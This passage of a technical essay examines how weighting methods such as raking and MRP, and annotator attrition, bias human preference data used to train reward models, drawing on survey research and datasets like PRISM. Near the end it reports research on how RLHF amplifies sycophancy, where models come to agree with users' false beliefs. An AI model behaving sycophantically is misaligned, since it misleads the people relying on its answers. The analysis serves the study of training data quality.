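These findings are compatible with HUMAINE's age differences, because a variable can explain very little about individuals and still bias an average. If two groups are the same size and the population is evenly split between two responses, the share of variance that group membership explains is the square of the gap between the groups, so a gap of 10 percentage points explains only 1%. Yet if one group made up 70% of the pool instead of 50%, the estimate would be off by two points, which is enough to reverse a close result. Prolific makes the same distinction. In its rankings, DeepSeek models placed three to four places higher among Americans than among Britons, although country is a weak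 predictor of any one person's vote.

By this standard, the running example exaggerates the effect of raking, because its four cells explain about 13% of the variance in the population's preferences. If the differences between the cells were scaled down proportionally to explain only 1%, raking would move the estimate by 2.6 points instead of 9.4.

Research on how people label text also finds that demographics are poor predictors of individual judgements. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) studied 5,002 Americans who had judged whether online comments were toxic. They started with a model that had a separate output layer for each annotator, then added layers shared by annotators of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. The added layers brought no significant improvement, and layers shared by randomly assigned groups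 did just as well. Among men, for example, the average F1 score was 68.0 without group layers, 67.7 with real groups and 67.6 with random ones.

That model had already learned from each annotator's other judgements, so demographics could add less. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) removed this advantage by testing on annotators who were not in the training data. The study combined five datasets with 2,614 annotators, who had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment or the safety of an AI conversation. It trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with the kind of scoring layer that reward models use.

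Giving the model an annotator's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions for annotators in its training data, but the gain almost disappeared for new annotators. The improvement came mainly from annotators whose combination of attributes nobody else in the test data shared, so the description identified them individually. Predictions for annotators with common combinations did not consistently improve.

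The 2025 result is evidence against raking on many variables, because a cell with one annotator mostly reflects that person's habits, and a large weight magnifies them. It is weaker evidence against raking on a few, because the experiments used fairly general material and scored predictions of single ratings, where a gap of several points between group averages could easily go unnoticed. Orlikowski and colleagues note that background seems to matter most when the text concerns the annotator's own group, as when LGBTQ people judge homophobic comments. The right variables therefore depend on the prompts.

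### Variables beyond basic demographics

Political polling shows how much other variables can add. *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018), a Pew Research Center study, compared answers to 24 questions with results from high-quality government surveys. The answers came from over 30,000 interviews with members of three online panels, who had volunteered much as annotators do.

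Before weighting, the estimates were wrong by 8.4 percentage points on average. Raking on age, sex, education, ethnicity and region reduced the error to 7.7 points. Adding voter registration, party, ideology and evangelical identity reduced it to 6.3. More complicated statistical methods improved on raking by at most 0.3 points. Increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 interviews reduced the margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5, but the average error stayed at 6.3.

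The benefit of weighting depended on the question. For political engagement, such as voting, a method that combined raking with two other techniques cut the average error from 22.3 points to 19.4 with demographics alone, and to 10.6 with the political variables added. For personal finances, weighting made the estimates worse. The panels were better educated than the public but also poorer, so giving graduates less weight made the weighted sample even poorer. Matching voter registration had the same effect, because registered voters tend to be better off. Mercer and colleagues suggest adding a direct measure of people's economic situation.

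Korean surveys show similar limits. Song and Hong describe Jang, Hong and Cho's 2014 simulation of presidential election polls, in which weighting on region, sex and age alone barely reduced the bias. Weighting helped more when the variables explained the answers better. *Sample Distortion in Social Surveys and Effects of Weighting Adjustment* (허, 윤 and 이, 2004) examined 18 telephone surveys, most of which had used quotas for those same three variables. Even after correction for region, sex and age, the samples had too many highly educated people and housewives, and too few self-employed and blue-collar workers. Raking on education and occupation as well changed the results considerably, but the surveys would then have needed samples 20–40% larger to keep their stated margins of error.

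Adding a variable doesn't always increase the margin of error much. In the Pew study, the political variables never raised the average margin of error by more than 0.2 points, and sometimes lowered it. Weighting can make an estimate more stable when the weights are closely related to the answers. Kish's formula can't show this improvement because it uses only the weights.

For preference data, political variables are likely to matter most on partisan subjects. When Mercer and colleagues added them to the adjustment, estimated support for the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, fell from 51% to 46%. Estimated agreement that immigrants strengthen the country fell only from 51% to 50%, and agreement that the economy unfairly favours the powerful stayed at 72%. A dataset of cooking and coding questions might therefore gain little from raking on party. PRISM was designed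 to elicit controversial conversations and might gain more, but its demographic questions did not cover party or income.

Attitudes can be more informative than any of these. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2024 study of sexism detection in which annotators' attitudes to the subject mattered more than their demographics. Prolific found that a model's share of wins against the same rival could differ by 25 to 40 percentage points between judging styles. But Prolific works out a participant's style from the ratings themselves, so nobody can know it in advance, and no statistical office publishes how common each style is in the population. Prolific is now asking earlier participants about their psychology, decision-making and attitudes to AI, all of which a developer could measure before any ratings begin.

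Any raking variable needs a trustworthy margin. No American government survey measures party or ideology, so Mercer and colleagues took those margins from other surveys. They took voter registration and demographics from two government surveys. Political margins can go out of date quickly, and raking to old party shares could hide a real change in opinion. Demographic margins change more slowly. Song and Hong found that the share of South Korea's registered population in each group defined by sex, age and province changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points over 15 months.

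The pool and the population figures also have to measure the same thing. Battaglia and colleagues give the example of income, which a survey may ask about in one question while the official figure adds up wages, benefits and dividends from several. They suggest raking on education or a simple measure of poverty instead if the two income measures differ too much.

### When cells run out of people

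A small pool limited Kirk and colleagues when they tried to bring PRISM's British and American samples closer to the census by selecting annotators rather than weighting them. They first excluded annotators who had withheld their demographics, those who had not completed equal numbers of each type of conversation, and non-binary annotators, for whom the census figures had no category. This left about 283 people in the British sample and 297 in the American one.

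Kirk and colleagues then tried to draw 300 people per country, with every combination of age, gender and ethnicity at its census share. Some targets were impossible to meet. For example, the target for Black women aged 18 to 24 was 0.83 people, and no Asian women aged 45 to 54 were available. When a combination had too few people, they took everyone in it and left the remaining places empty, which reduced the samples to 243 British and 230 American annotators. The samples still differed from the census by up to about seven percentage points, with too few people over 65 in the British sample and too many white people in the American one.

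Kirk and colleagues point out that the smaller samples may represent the population less well on characteristics they did not record. Raking would have kept all 297 eligible Americans and, if a solution existed, matched the margins exactly. Cutting the sample from 297 people to 230 loses as much precision as weighting with a design effect of 1.29, so raking would have lost less unless its design effect was higher. Raking could also have matched the margins without any Asian women aged 45 to 54, by giving more weight to other Asian people and other women of that age, but the judgements of Asian women in that age group would still have been missing.

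Even a huge dataset can have empty demographic categories if they are fine enough. Song and Hong studied a million invented Korean profiles meant to match the country's demographics. With six age groups, all 204 combinations of age, sex and province contained at least one profile. With five-year age bands, one of the 544 combinations was empty, and with single years of age, 25 of the 2,754 were.

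Sparse cells can make weighting counterproductive. In *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media*, Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues (2021) used the language of six million Twitter users to predict health and life satisfaction in American counties. Standard raking and post-stratification did not improve the predictions and often made them less accurate. They attribute this partly to sparse cells and partly to having to guess users' demographics from their tweets. After they merged sparse categories, smoothed the population estimates and corrected the distribution of the guesses, the weighted predictions explained 17.8% more variance on average than unweighted ones. Sparse cells are just as much of a problem for preference data, though guessing is less of one because annotators can state their age and education.

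Merging categories brings back some bias. Suppose people aged 65 to 74 are 5% of a pool of 1,000 annotators but 10% of the population, and people 75 or over are 1% of the pool but 8% of the population. Raking on age alone gives each of the ten oldest annotators a weight of 8, and the effective sample size is 643. Merging the two groups gives everyone 65 or over a weight of 3 and raises the effective sample size to 797, but the oldest group then makes up 3% of the total weight instead of 8%. If the two groups' preferences differ by 20 percentage points, the estimate is off by one percentage point, and this added bias roughly cancels the gain in precision. Merging would be worthwhile if their preferences were more alike.

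### Limiting the weights

Another method that usually lowers the variance is trimming, which means reducing any weight above a chosen maximum to that maximum. Some statisticians also raise very small weights to a minimum. The trimmed weights no longer match the margins, and Battaglia and colleagues explain that trimming is worthwhile only if it lowers the variance by more than it raises the squared bias.

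Bounded calibration searches for weights within the limits that still match every margin. Battaglia and colleagues describe two methods that apply the limits during raking, while the weights are converging. The table compares trimming and bounded calibration in the running example, whose largest weight is 2.14.

| Method | Under 45 | Degree | Effective sample size | Prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
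| Raking | 45% | 35% | 726 | 48.3% |
| Raking, then trimming to 1.5 | 52% | 40% | 834 | 50.3% |
| Raking with a limit of 2 | 45% | 35% | 733 | 47.8% |
| Target population | 45% | 35% | | 47.4% |

Trimming the weights undoes enough of the correction that response A wins again, and the gain in precision doesn't make up for the added bias. By a rough calculation, trimming would reduce the total error only in a pool with the same proportions but fewer than about 60 people.

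With the limit built in, the older non-graduates' weight falls to exactly 2, and the older graduates' weight rises from 1.22 to 1.5 to make up the difference. The margins still match, but the association between age and education has changed. As with linear calibration, the change happens to bring the estimate closer to the truth here. If the pool's association had been right, the limit would have added an error of about half a point.

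The margins also restrict how low the limit on weights can go. In the example, the weights of the 300 older annotators must total 550, an average of 1.83, so raking has no solution if the limit is lower than that. Song and Hong describe rules for Korean election polls that require weighting ratios by sex, age group and region to stay between 0.7 and 1.5. A Korean pollster with this pool would have to find more older people.

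### Borrowing strength across groups

Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) is another way to handle small cells. A statistical model estimates the preferences in every cell, using information from similar cells. The statistician then averages these estimates, weighting each one by its cell's share of the population. No annotator needs a large weight, because the population shares apply to the cell estimates, not to individual people.

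The borrowing is easiest to see with a single variable. The model's estimate for group $g$ is a compromise between the average of its own members, $\bar{y}_g$, and the average for everyone, $\bar{y}$:

$$\hat{m}_g = \lambda_g\,\bar{y}_g + (1-\lambda_g)\,\bar{y}, \qquad \lambda_g = \frac{n_g}{n_g + \sigma^2/\tau^2}$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of annotators in the group, $\sigma^2$ is the variance between people within a group, and $\tau^2$ is the variance between the groups' true averages. The model estimates both variances from the data. For an evenly split question on which groups typically differ from the average by five percentage points, $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ is about 100. Suppose 90% of a group prefers A and 50% of all annotators do. The model's estimate for the group is 82% if it has 400 members but only 54% if it has 10, because so few people could easily differ from the average by chance.

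With several variables, the model adds up an effect for each of a cell's characteristics, so it can make an estimate for a cell with no annotators. For Asian women aged 45 to 54, it would add the effects estimated from other Asian people, other women and other people of that age. The estimate would be wrong if these women's preferences differed from the sum of those effects.

MRP makes it practical to adjust for more variables. *The most important aspect of a statistical analysis* (2018), a blog post responding to Pew's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples*, argues that complex methods can matter for this reason. The Pew study did not test MRP, and it gave every method the same variables, so it could not show the advantage of a method that can handle more.

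The drawback is bias towards the average. If 90% of the small group really preferred A, and the group made up a tenth of the population, an estimate of 54% for the group would put the population figure 3.6 points too low. Raking would have no such bias, but it would rely entirely on the group's ten annotators.

HUMAINE uses a close relative of MRP. Petrova and colleagues gave each model $i$ a baseline score $\theta_i$ and adjustments $u$ for each age, ethnic and political group, which their method pulls towards zero unless the data support a difference. They then calculated a score for the whole population:

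$$\theta_i^{\text{pop}} = \theta_i + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\left(\sum_a p_a u_{ia} + \sum_e p_e u_{ie} + \sum_v p_v u_{iv}\right)$$

where $p_a$, $p_e$ and $p_v$ are the population shares of the age, ethnic and political groups. The factor $1/\sqrt{3}$ keeps the three sets of adjustments together on the same scale as one. Because the adjustments simply add up, the calculation needs only the margins, whereas full MRP needs the joint distribution. It has no adjustment for combinations, such as older Democrats. It also averages the groups' scores and not their votes, which gives a somewhat different result when groups disagree strongly.

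Using MRP to train a reward model takes more work than raking. As Mercer and colleagues note, it needs a separate model for every question in a survey, and in preference data each pair of responses is a separate question. MRP therefore produces no single set of weights to put into the training loss. If many annotators have judged the same pair, a developer could use MRP to estimate the share $\hat{p}$ of the population that prefers A, and train the reward model to match it with the loss

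$$-\hat{p}\,\log\sigma(r_A-r_B) - (1-\hat{p})\,\log\sigma(r_B-r_A)$$

For datasets like PRISM, with one annotator per conversation, the developer could instead give the reward model each annotator's demographics during training, then average its predictions across demographic groups, weighted by each group's share of the population. Such a model could learn from both similar people and similar prompts. Experiments by Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) suggest that it might also learn to identify individual annotators from their demographics, so the developer should test it on people whose judgements were not in the training data.

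## What raking does when staying depends on preference

Raking, post-stratification and MRP all use the annotators in a cell to represent everyone else in it, but attrition can make those annotators unrepresentative. Suppose people who prefer cautious answers grow tired of reading reckless ones and quit. The older non-graduates who remain still have the right age, education and survey weight, but they like caution less than those who left.

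### Three kinds of attrition

Statisticians classify missing data by what determines who is missing. Let $R$ be 1 for an annotator who stays and 0 for one who leaves. Let $X$ be the annotator's cell, and let $Y$ be 1 if they prefer response A and 0 otherwise.

| Type | Chance of staying | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | The same for everyone | A payment fault closes some accounts by chance |
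| Missing at random | $P(R=1 \mid X,Y) = P(R=1 \mid X)$ | Older people leave more often, but leavers and stayers of the same age and education have the same preferences on average |
| Missing not at random | Depends on $Y$ even within a cell | People who prefer cautious answers leave more often than others of the same age and education |

The name "missing at random" is misleading, since attrition can be heavy and very uneven and still qualify. Attrition is missing at random if the recorded variables account for any link between staying and preference. If graduates leave more often and prefer different answers, attrition is not at random for a developer who records only age, but it may be at random for one who also records education. The type of attrition can also differ between prompts. People who dislike graphic content might leave in large numbers, which would distort the data on violent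 stories but not the data on recipes.

Dropout can skew the preference data even when annotators leave for reasons other than their preferences. If night-shift workers tend to quit and also tend to like blunt answers, the annotators who stay will underrepresent that preference.

The *balance* paper retells a famous case of people selecting themselves by opinion, the *Literary Digest* poll of the 1936 US presidential election. The magazine polled 10 million people, received about 2.4 million replies and predicted a clear win for Alf Landon. Franklin Roosevelt won with over 60% of the vote. The mailing list over-represented richer people, which weights might have partly corrected. But later research suggests that the larger problem was that people who strongly disliked Roosevelt were more willing to reply.

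Individual comparisons can go missing in the same way when annotators skip prompts. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes a similar problem in data from ordinary use, such as whether a user copied an answer. Some answers are more likely than others to get a visible reaction, so a missing reaction doesn't mean the user disliked the answer.

### When raking removes the bias

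Raking gives the right answer, apart from chance variation, if the annotators who stay have the same average preferences as everyone else in their cell and at least one of two further conditions holds.

One condition concerns who ends up in the pool. Let $s_c$ be the fraction of people in cell $c$ who both join and stay. Weighting each stayer by $1/s_c$ would restore every cell to its population share. Suppose that this inverse is a product of one factor for each variable:

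$$\frac{1}{s_c} = u_{a(c)} \, v_{e(c)}$$

where $a(c)$ and $e(c)$ are the cell's age group and education level. These weights then have the same form as raked weights, and they match the population's margins. Only one set of weights does both, so raking must find it.

Little and Wu (1991), in *Models for Contingency Tables with Known Margins*, showed that when a sample is drawn from a population that differs from the target, raking and three rival methods are each the maximum-likelihood solution for a different model of how the two populations are related. Yi and Bhattacharya (2016), in *Constrained Inference When the Sampled and Target Populations Differ*, restate the model for raking as one in which the logarithm of the ratio between a cell's target share and its sampled share is a sum of one term per constraint, which is the product form above. In the model for linear calibration, the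 ratio itself is such a sum. A developer who chooses raking therefore makes an assumption, stated or not, about how people came to be in the pool.

Raking also works if age and education each shift the share preferring A by a fixed number of percentage points. The average then depends only on the margins, so raking gets it right even if it gets the cell proportions wrong.

Zhao and Percival (2015), in *Entropy balancing is doubly robust*, proved a similar two-way guarantee for entropy balancing, a method of comparing groups in observational studies that minimises the same divergence as raking. Their selection model is logistic, so the factors multiply the odds of selection rather than the probability. The difference is negligible when the pool is a tiny fraction of the population, but it can matter when a developer rakes 600 stayers back to the margins of the 1,000 people recruited.

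Hartman, Hazlett and Sterbenz (2021), in *kpop*, show what happens when both conditions fail. Four groups, defined by gender and college education, each make up a quarter of a population. 80% of college-educated women and 20% of everyone else support a policy, so true support is 35%. The sample matches the population in being half women and half college-educated, but three-quarters of its women went to college, compared with half in the population. Raking leaves every weight at 1 because both margins are already correct, so the estimate is 42.5%. (The printed table also gives three-quarters for the men, but the margins match only if it is a quarter. The estimate is the same either way.)

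That error disappears if the developer rakes on the combination of gender and education. An unrecorded trait is harder to correct for. Hartman and colleagues give the example of interest in politics, which affects both people's opinions and their willingness to answer political surveys. They note that no adjustment fully removes the resulting bias, though the recorded variables reduce it to the extent that they predict the trait. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) warns that raking is inconsistent when its variables don't fully account for who is in the sample, so the estimate may not approach the truth as the sample grows. The warning is slightly too broad, because factors the variables miss cause bias only if they are related to the answers.

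Recording more variables makes it more plausible that stayers and leavers in the same cell agree, but it also leaves more cells empty. *Multilevel calibration weighting for survey data* (Ben-Michael, Feller and Hartman, 2021) combined eight characteristics of American voters and got 12,347 cells for a poll of 2,062 people. The cells with at least one respondent covered less than a quarter of the population. Raking can still be used when cells are empty, but it then depends more on the two further conditions.

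### The error that remains

Ben-Michael and colleagues split the error of any weighted estimate into two parts. Let $p_c$ be cell $c$'s share of the population and $\hat{p}_c$ its share after weighting. Let $m_c$ be the true share of the cell that prefers A, and $m_c^{\text{stay}}$ the share among its stayers. The estimate is $\sum_c \hat{p}_c\, m_c^{\text{stay}}$ and the truth is $\sum_c p_c\, m_c$. Adding and subtracting $\sum_c \hat{p}_c\, m_c$ gives

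$$\text{error} = \sum_c \hat{p}_c\,\big(m_c^{\text{stay}} - m_c\big) + \sum_c \big(\hat{p}_c - p_c\big)\,m_c$$

The first sum is the error that arises when the annotators who stay are unrepresentative. The second is the error from wrong cell shares, and it is the only one raking can correct.

With two variables of two categories each, the second sum is small unless the variables interact strongly. Fixing the margins leaves only one number free, the share of young graduates. If raking makes that share too large by $\delta$, the error is

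$$\delta\,\big(m_{\text{young, degree}} - m_{\text{young, none}} - m_{\text{old, degree}} + m_{\text{old, none}}\big)$$

In the running example, $\delta$ was 4.8 percentage points and the bracketed term was 0.2, so the raked estimate differed from the post-stratified one by only one point.

The first sum has no such limit. If the recruits in a cell were typical of it and a fraction $q_c$ of them stayed, then

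$$m_c^{\text{stay}} - m_c = (1-q_c)\big(m_c^{\text{stay}} - m_c^{\text{leave}}\big)$$

so the error depends on how many people left and how different they were. When 90% of a cell stays and 40% of the cell prefers A, the share among stayers can't exceed 44%. When only 30% stays, it could be anything from zero to 100%. Cells that lose many people also tend to get large weights, so raking often relies most on the stayers whose preferences are least certain.

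### A case where raking works

The cases below use the same four cells as before, with 1,000 stayers in the first. The table gives each cell's share of the pool and the true share of its people who prefer response A.

| | Under 45, degree | Under 45, no degree | 45+, degree | 45+, no degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the pool | 45% | 25% | 10% | 20% |
| Share after raking | 22.8% | 22.2% | 12.2% | 42.8% |
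| Truly prefer A | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% |

Suppose the data lost to attrition are missing at random, so the annotators who stay in each cell have these same preferences. The unweighted estimate is 59.5% because the pool has too many young people and graduates. Raking lowers it to 52.5%.

The raked estimate is correct whether or not the population's cells match the raked table, because being under 45 adds 20 points to the preference for A regardless of education, and having a degree adds 10 regardless of age. With 45% of people under 45 and 35% holding degrees, the population figure must be $40 + 0.45 \times 20 + 0.35 \times 10 = 52.5\%$. The population shares assumed earlier for post-stratification (18%, 27%, 17% and 38%) give the same figure.

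### A case where raking does nothing

Now suppose a developer recruits 1,000 annotators in the same proportions, and that half the people in every cell prefer a cautious answer to a more direct one. Of those who prefer the cautious answer, 40% stay, compared with 80% of the others.

Each cell loses exactly 40% of its members. The 600 stayers have the same mix of ages and education levels as the original recruits, so a check of the margins would find no sign of trouble. A developer might even take the equal losses as evidence that people left at random. But the share of stayers who prefer the cautious answer is

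$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.8} = 33.3\%$$

in every cell. Raking still corrects the pool's age and education, but it averages four identical figures, so the estimate doesn't move. Post-stratification and MRP on these variables would fail in the same way.

The effect on the reward model is easy to calculate. Within a cell, attrition multiplies the odds of preferring the cautious answer by the ratio of the two staying rates, here 0.4/0.8. The fitted Bradley–Terry gap is the logarithm of the odds, so it shifts by

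$$\log\frac{0.4}{0.8} = -0.69$$

The gap should be zero because the population is evenly split, but the reward model scores the cautious answer 0.69 points lower.

### A case where raking does harm

This case is the same as the first, except that 80% of the older non-graduates who stayed prefer A. The true figure for that cell is still 40%. This would happen if the developer had recruited 667 older non-graduates and kept 60% of those who preferred A but only 10% of the rest, leaving 160 supporters of A and 40 others.

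| Estimate of the share preferring A | Error from cell shares | Error from unrepresentative stayers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | +7.0 points | +8.0 points | 67.5% |
| Raked | 0 | +17.1 points | 69.6% |
| Truth | | | 52.5% |

Raking removes the seven points of demographic error, but it also raises older non-graduates' share of the total weight from 20% to 42.8%, which more than doubles the effect of their unrepresentative preferences. The raked estimate is therefore worse than the unweighted one, even though the raked pool matches the population on age and education.

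Raking would produce a larger error than leaving the data unweighted only if more than about 71% of the remaining older non-graduates preferred A. At 60%, the raked estimate would be off by 8.6 points and the unweighted one by 11.

If the stayers were less keen on A than the rest of their cell, a much smaller gap would be enough to make raking do worse than no weighting. The two errors in the unweighted estimate would partly cancel, and raking would remove one and magnify the other. It would do worse whenever fewer than about 29% of the cell's stayers preferred A. A developer can't tell from the stayers alone which situation applies. Barratt and colleagues state that their method assumes the data have no non-response bias or that someone has already corrected it.

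### Why more comparisons do not help

Meng (2018), a Harvard statistician, derived an identity that separates the quality of a dataset from its size in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*. Take a population of $N$ people, of whom $n$ end up in the data, and let $f = n/N$. Writing $E$ for an average over the whole population, the average preference among those in the data is $E[RY]/E[R]$. Its error is therefore

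$$\frac{E[RY]}{E[R]} - E[Y] = \frac{E[RY] - E[R]\,E[Y]}{E[R]} = \frac{\text{Cov}(R,Y)}{f}$$

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of $R$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. This gives

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between being in the data and preferring A, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the preference in the population. The identity is pure algebra and needs no assumption about why people left.

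In the second case, the population is the 1,000 recruits, $f$ is 0.6, $\sigma$ is 0.5 and $\rho$ is −0.41, so the product is −16.7 percentage points. By Meng's formula for effective sample size, which counts this systematic error as well as random error, the 600 stayers give an estimate about as accurate as one from nine annotators chosen at random.

Recruiting 100,000 people instead of 1,000 would change none of these numbers if people left at the same rates. The estimate would still be 17 points too low, but its conventional margin of error would shrink from 3.8 points with 600 stayers to 0.4 points with 60,000. Meng calls this growing confidence in a biased estimate the Big Data Paradox.

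Asking the same 600 stayers for more comparisons helps even less. Extra comparisons measure each stayer's preferences more precisely, but they don't change who stayed. The extra comparisons can also add to the bias by giving the most committed stayers more influence, unless each annotator's training loss is divided by their number of comparisons.

These correlations can be too small to notice. For a pool of 1,000 drawn from a country of 260 million adults, a correlation of 0.0004 would put the estimate for an evenly split question off by 10 percentage points. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it in a large 2016 election survey. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be no more accurate than a random sample of 400.

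*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) applied the framework to surveys taken during the pandemic. One received about 250,000 responses a week and overestimated the share of adults who had had a first COVID-19 vaccine dose by 17 percentage points. In reply, *Big data, big problems* (2021) argues that the identity doesn't directly apply when the answers themselves contain errors. This objection matters for preference data too, because annotators misread responses and click carelessly, which adds a separate error that the correlation with staying doesn't measure.

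Meng also gives a version for weighted data:

$$\text{error} = \tilde{\rho} \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f+CV^2}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here $CV$ is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean, and $\tilde{\rho}$ is the correlation between preference and a variable equal to the weight for people in the data and zero for everyone else. Uneven weights always increase the middle factor, so weighting helps only if it reduces the correlation enough to offset that increase. In the third case, assuming the pool is a tiny part of the population, raking increases the middle factor by 17%. The correlation would have to fall by 15% to offset this, but it falls by less than 3%.

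Nobody can calculate $\rho$ from the final dataset, because everyone in it has $R=1$. Estimating it requires outside information, such as earlier records of the preferences of annotators who dropped out.

### How optimisation enlarges the error

Reinforcement learning would magnify the second case's error of 0.69 points, because it multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, with $\beta$ again the penalty strength. If attrition alone produced the gap, training therefore multiplies the starting odds of the cautious answer by

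$$\left(\frac{\text{staying rate of people who prefer it}}{\text{staying rate of the others}}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The next table assumes an evenly split population and a starting model that gives each answer half the time.

| Staying rates (prefer cautious, others) | Stayers who prefer cautious | Reward gap | Cautious answers, $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 60% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
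| 57%, 63% | 47.5% | −0.10 | 47.5% | 45% | 27% |
| 50%, 70% | 41.7% | −0.34 | 41.7% | 34% | 3% |
| 40%, 80% | 33.3% | −0.69 | 33.3% | 20% | 0.1% |

With a weak penalty, a six-point difference in staying rates is enough to make cautious answers uncommon. Real training only approximates this solution and may stop well short of it. Selecting the best of several answers can make cautious answers even rarer. If the reward depended only on whether an answer was cautious, a system that drew ten answers and kept the highest-scoring one would give a cautious answer about one time in a thousand, however small the gap.

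The distortion can also spread across prompts. If the people who left preferred caution on medical, legal and financial questions, caution would lose in the training data on all three subjects, and the reward model could learn to give it lower rewards in general. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this step for models that agree with users' false beliefs. They prove that training makes a behaviour more common exactly when, among the starting model's responses, the behaviour is positively correlated with $e^{r/\beta}$. For light training, this condition reduces to responses with the behaviour having a higher average reward than responses without it. In their experiments, such reward gaps were common, and behaviour drifted in every configuration.

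Shapira and colleagues attribute the gaps to bias in annotators' judgements, not to attrition. But their proof takes the reward as given, so it applies equally to a reward that is wrong because of who stayed. The proof also shows that a starting model already nearly certain of its answer is partly protected, because it has little room to shift, though this protection is limited when the penalty is weak. With the gap of −0.69 and $\beta=0.1$, a model that started by giving the cautious answer 99.99% of the time would still give it 91% of the time, but one that started at 99% would end at 9%.

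Changing the training objective can prevent the amplification. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) replaces the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the language model gives each answer in proportion to the preferences the reward model has learned. In tests on two language models, this reduced the mismatch between the language model and the reward model by 29% and 41%. With this objective, the language model in the second case would ideally give the cautious answer 33% of the time instead of 0.1%. That is still 17 points below the population's 50%, because of the annotators who quit.

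## Evidence on which annotators join, stay and leave

A person's judgements reach a reward model only if that person joins a platform, accepts the task and finishes it. Some projects also ask people to return for later rounds, and many remove judgements that fail quality checks. Small selection effects at each stage can add up. Suppose people who prefer a cautious answer are 10% less likely than others of the same age and education to get through each of these five stages. If the population is evenly split, only 37% of the final annotators will prefer the cautious answer, and the fitted score gap will shift by $5\log 0.9$, or about −0.53.

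Most published evidence covers a single stage, and much of it comes from surveys and experiments, not preference datasets.

### Joining a platform

PRISM and HUMAINE both recruited their annotators on Prolific, whose members may differ from the public in ways that demographics don't capture. In late 2024, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis asked two groups of American adults the same questions about AI for *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (2026). One group was 1,510 Prolific members chosen with the platform's "Representative Sample" option. The other was 1,099 people whom Ipsos and other survey companies recruited to match the census on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income.

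| | Prolific | Ipsos |
|---|---|---|
| Support a ban on developing sentient AI | 57% | 66% |
| Have had a conversation with a robot or AI | 64% | 29% |
| Have had no experience with robots or AI | 16% | 48% |
| Work with AI | 31% | 19% |
| No religion, agnostic or atheist | 36% | 22% |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 6% | 47% |

Pauketat and colleagues weighted both samples to the census before comparing answers. The survey's 2023 wave used raking for this weighting, according to *Public opinion on AI safety*, a summary of the survey's earlier results. After weighting, the two samples still differed significantly on 82% of the questions. Prolific members showed less moral concern for AI and saw less risk from it. The Prolific sample's weights had a design effect of only 1.19, too low to indicate a problem.

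Some of this could be ordinary demographic bias. The Prolific weights covered age, sex and ethnicity but not education or income, and fewer than 1% of the Prolific sample had left school without a diploma, compared with 8% in the census figures. Pauketat and colleagues therefore used a method called Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition to work out how much of each gap the recorded traits could explain. It splits the difference between the two samples' average answers, $\bar{y}_I$ for Ipsos and $\bar{y}_P$ for Prolific, into two parts:

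$$\bar{y}_I - \bar{y}_P = \sum_k \beta_k\,(\bar{x}_{Ik} - \bar{x}_{Pk}) + U$$

Here $\bar{x}_{Ik}$ and $\bar{x}_{Pk}$ are the samples' averages on trait $k$, and $\beta_k$ measures how much answers change with that trait. The sum is the gap we would expect from the samples' differences on these traits. The remainder, $U$, is the gap between people with the same recorded traits.

The traits, which included age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI, explained only 4% of the gap in moral concern between the Ipsos and Prolific samples. On perceived threat, the Ipsos sample scored 0.25 points higher, but its make-up alone would have put it 0.10 points lower, so the gap between similar people was 0.35 points. Adjusting for these traits would therefore have moved the Prolific result further from the Ipsos one. Pauketat and colleagues conclude that it would be difficult to reproduce the Ipsos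 results by adjusting Prolific data for demographics or by selecting Prolific members with little exposure to AI.

However, the comparison has no known right answer. Ipsos's respondents also chose to join survey panels, and one group may have answered more carefully than the other. The questions were about attitudes to AI, and people who disagree about sentient machines may still agree about which of two recipes is clearer.

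Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination can be checked against US health authorities' counts of doses. Bradley and colleagues examined the Facebook survey described earlier, which was 17 percentage points too high, and one by the Census Bureau. The Census Bureau's survey was 14 points too high despite having 75,000 responses per wave, according to Oxford Sparks' *Key surveys overestimate COVID-19 vaccination rates in the USA* (2021). The study's preprint, *Are We There Yet?* by Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), also covers a survey by Axios and Ipsos with about 1,000 respondents, and identifies the two larger surveys as the biased ones.

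Both large surveys used weights, but according to UA Magazine, the Census Bureau's included ethnicity and education and the Facebook survey's did not. The three-point difference between their errors doesn't measure the effect of those variables, because the surveys also recruited people differently. But the Census Bureau's survey still had an error of 14 points after weighting on them, so vaccinated people must have been more likely to respond than unvaccinated people with the same recorded characteristics.

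Commercial annotation may attract a different group of people. Zhang and colleagues hired their 3,603 annotators through a data-labelling company that paid between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education, while PRISM paid £9. Half of their annotators completed 26 conversations or fewer, and a small number completed many more. Annotators who stop after a few conversations remain in the dataset but have had less chance to express their preferences across different subjects.

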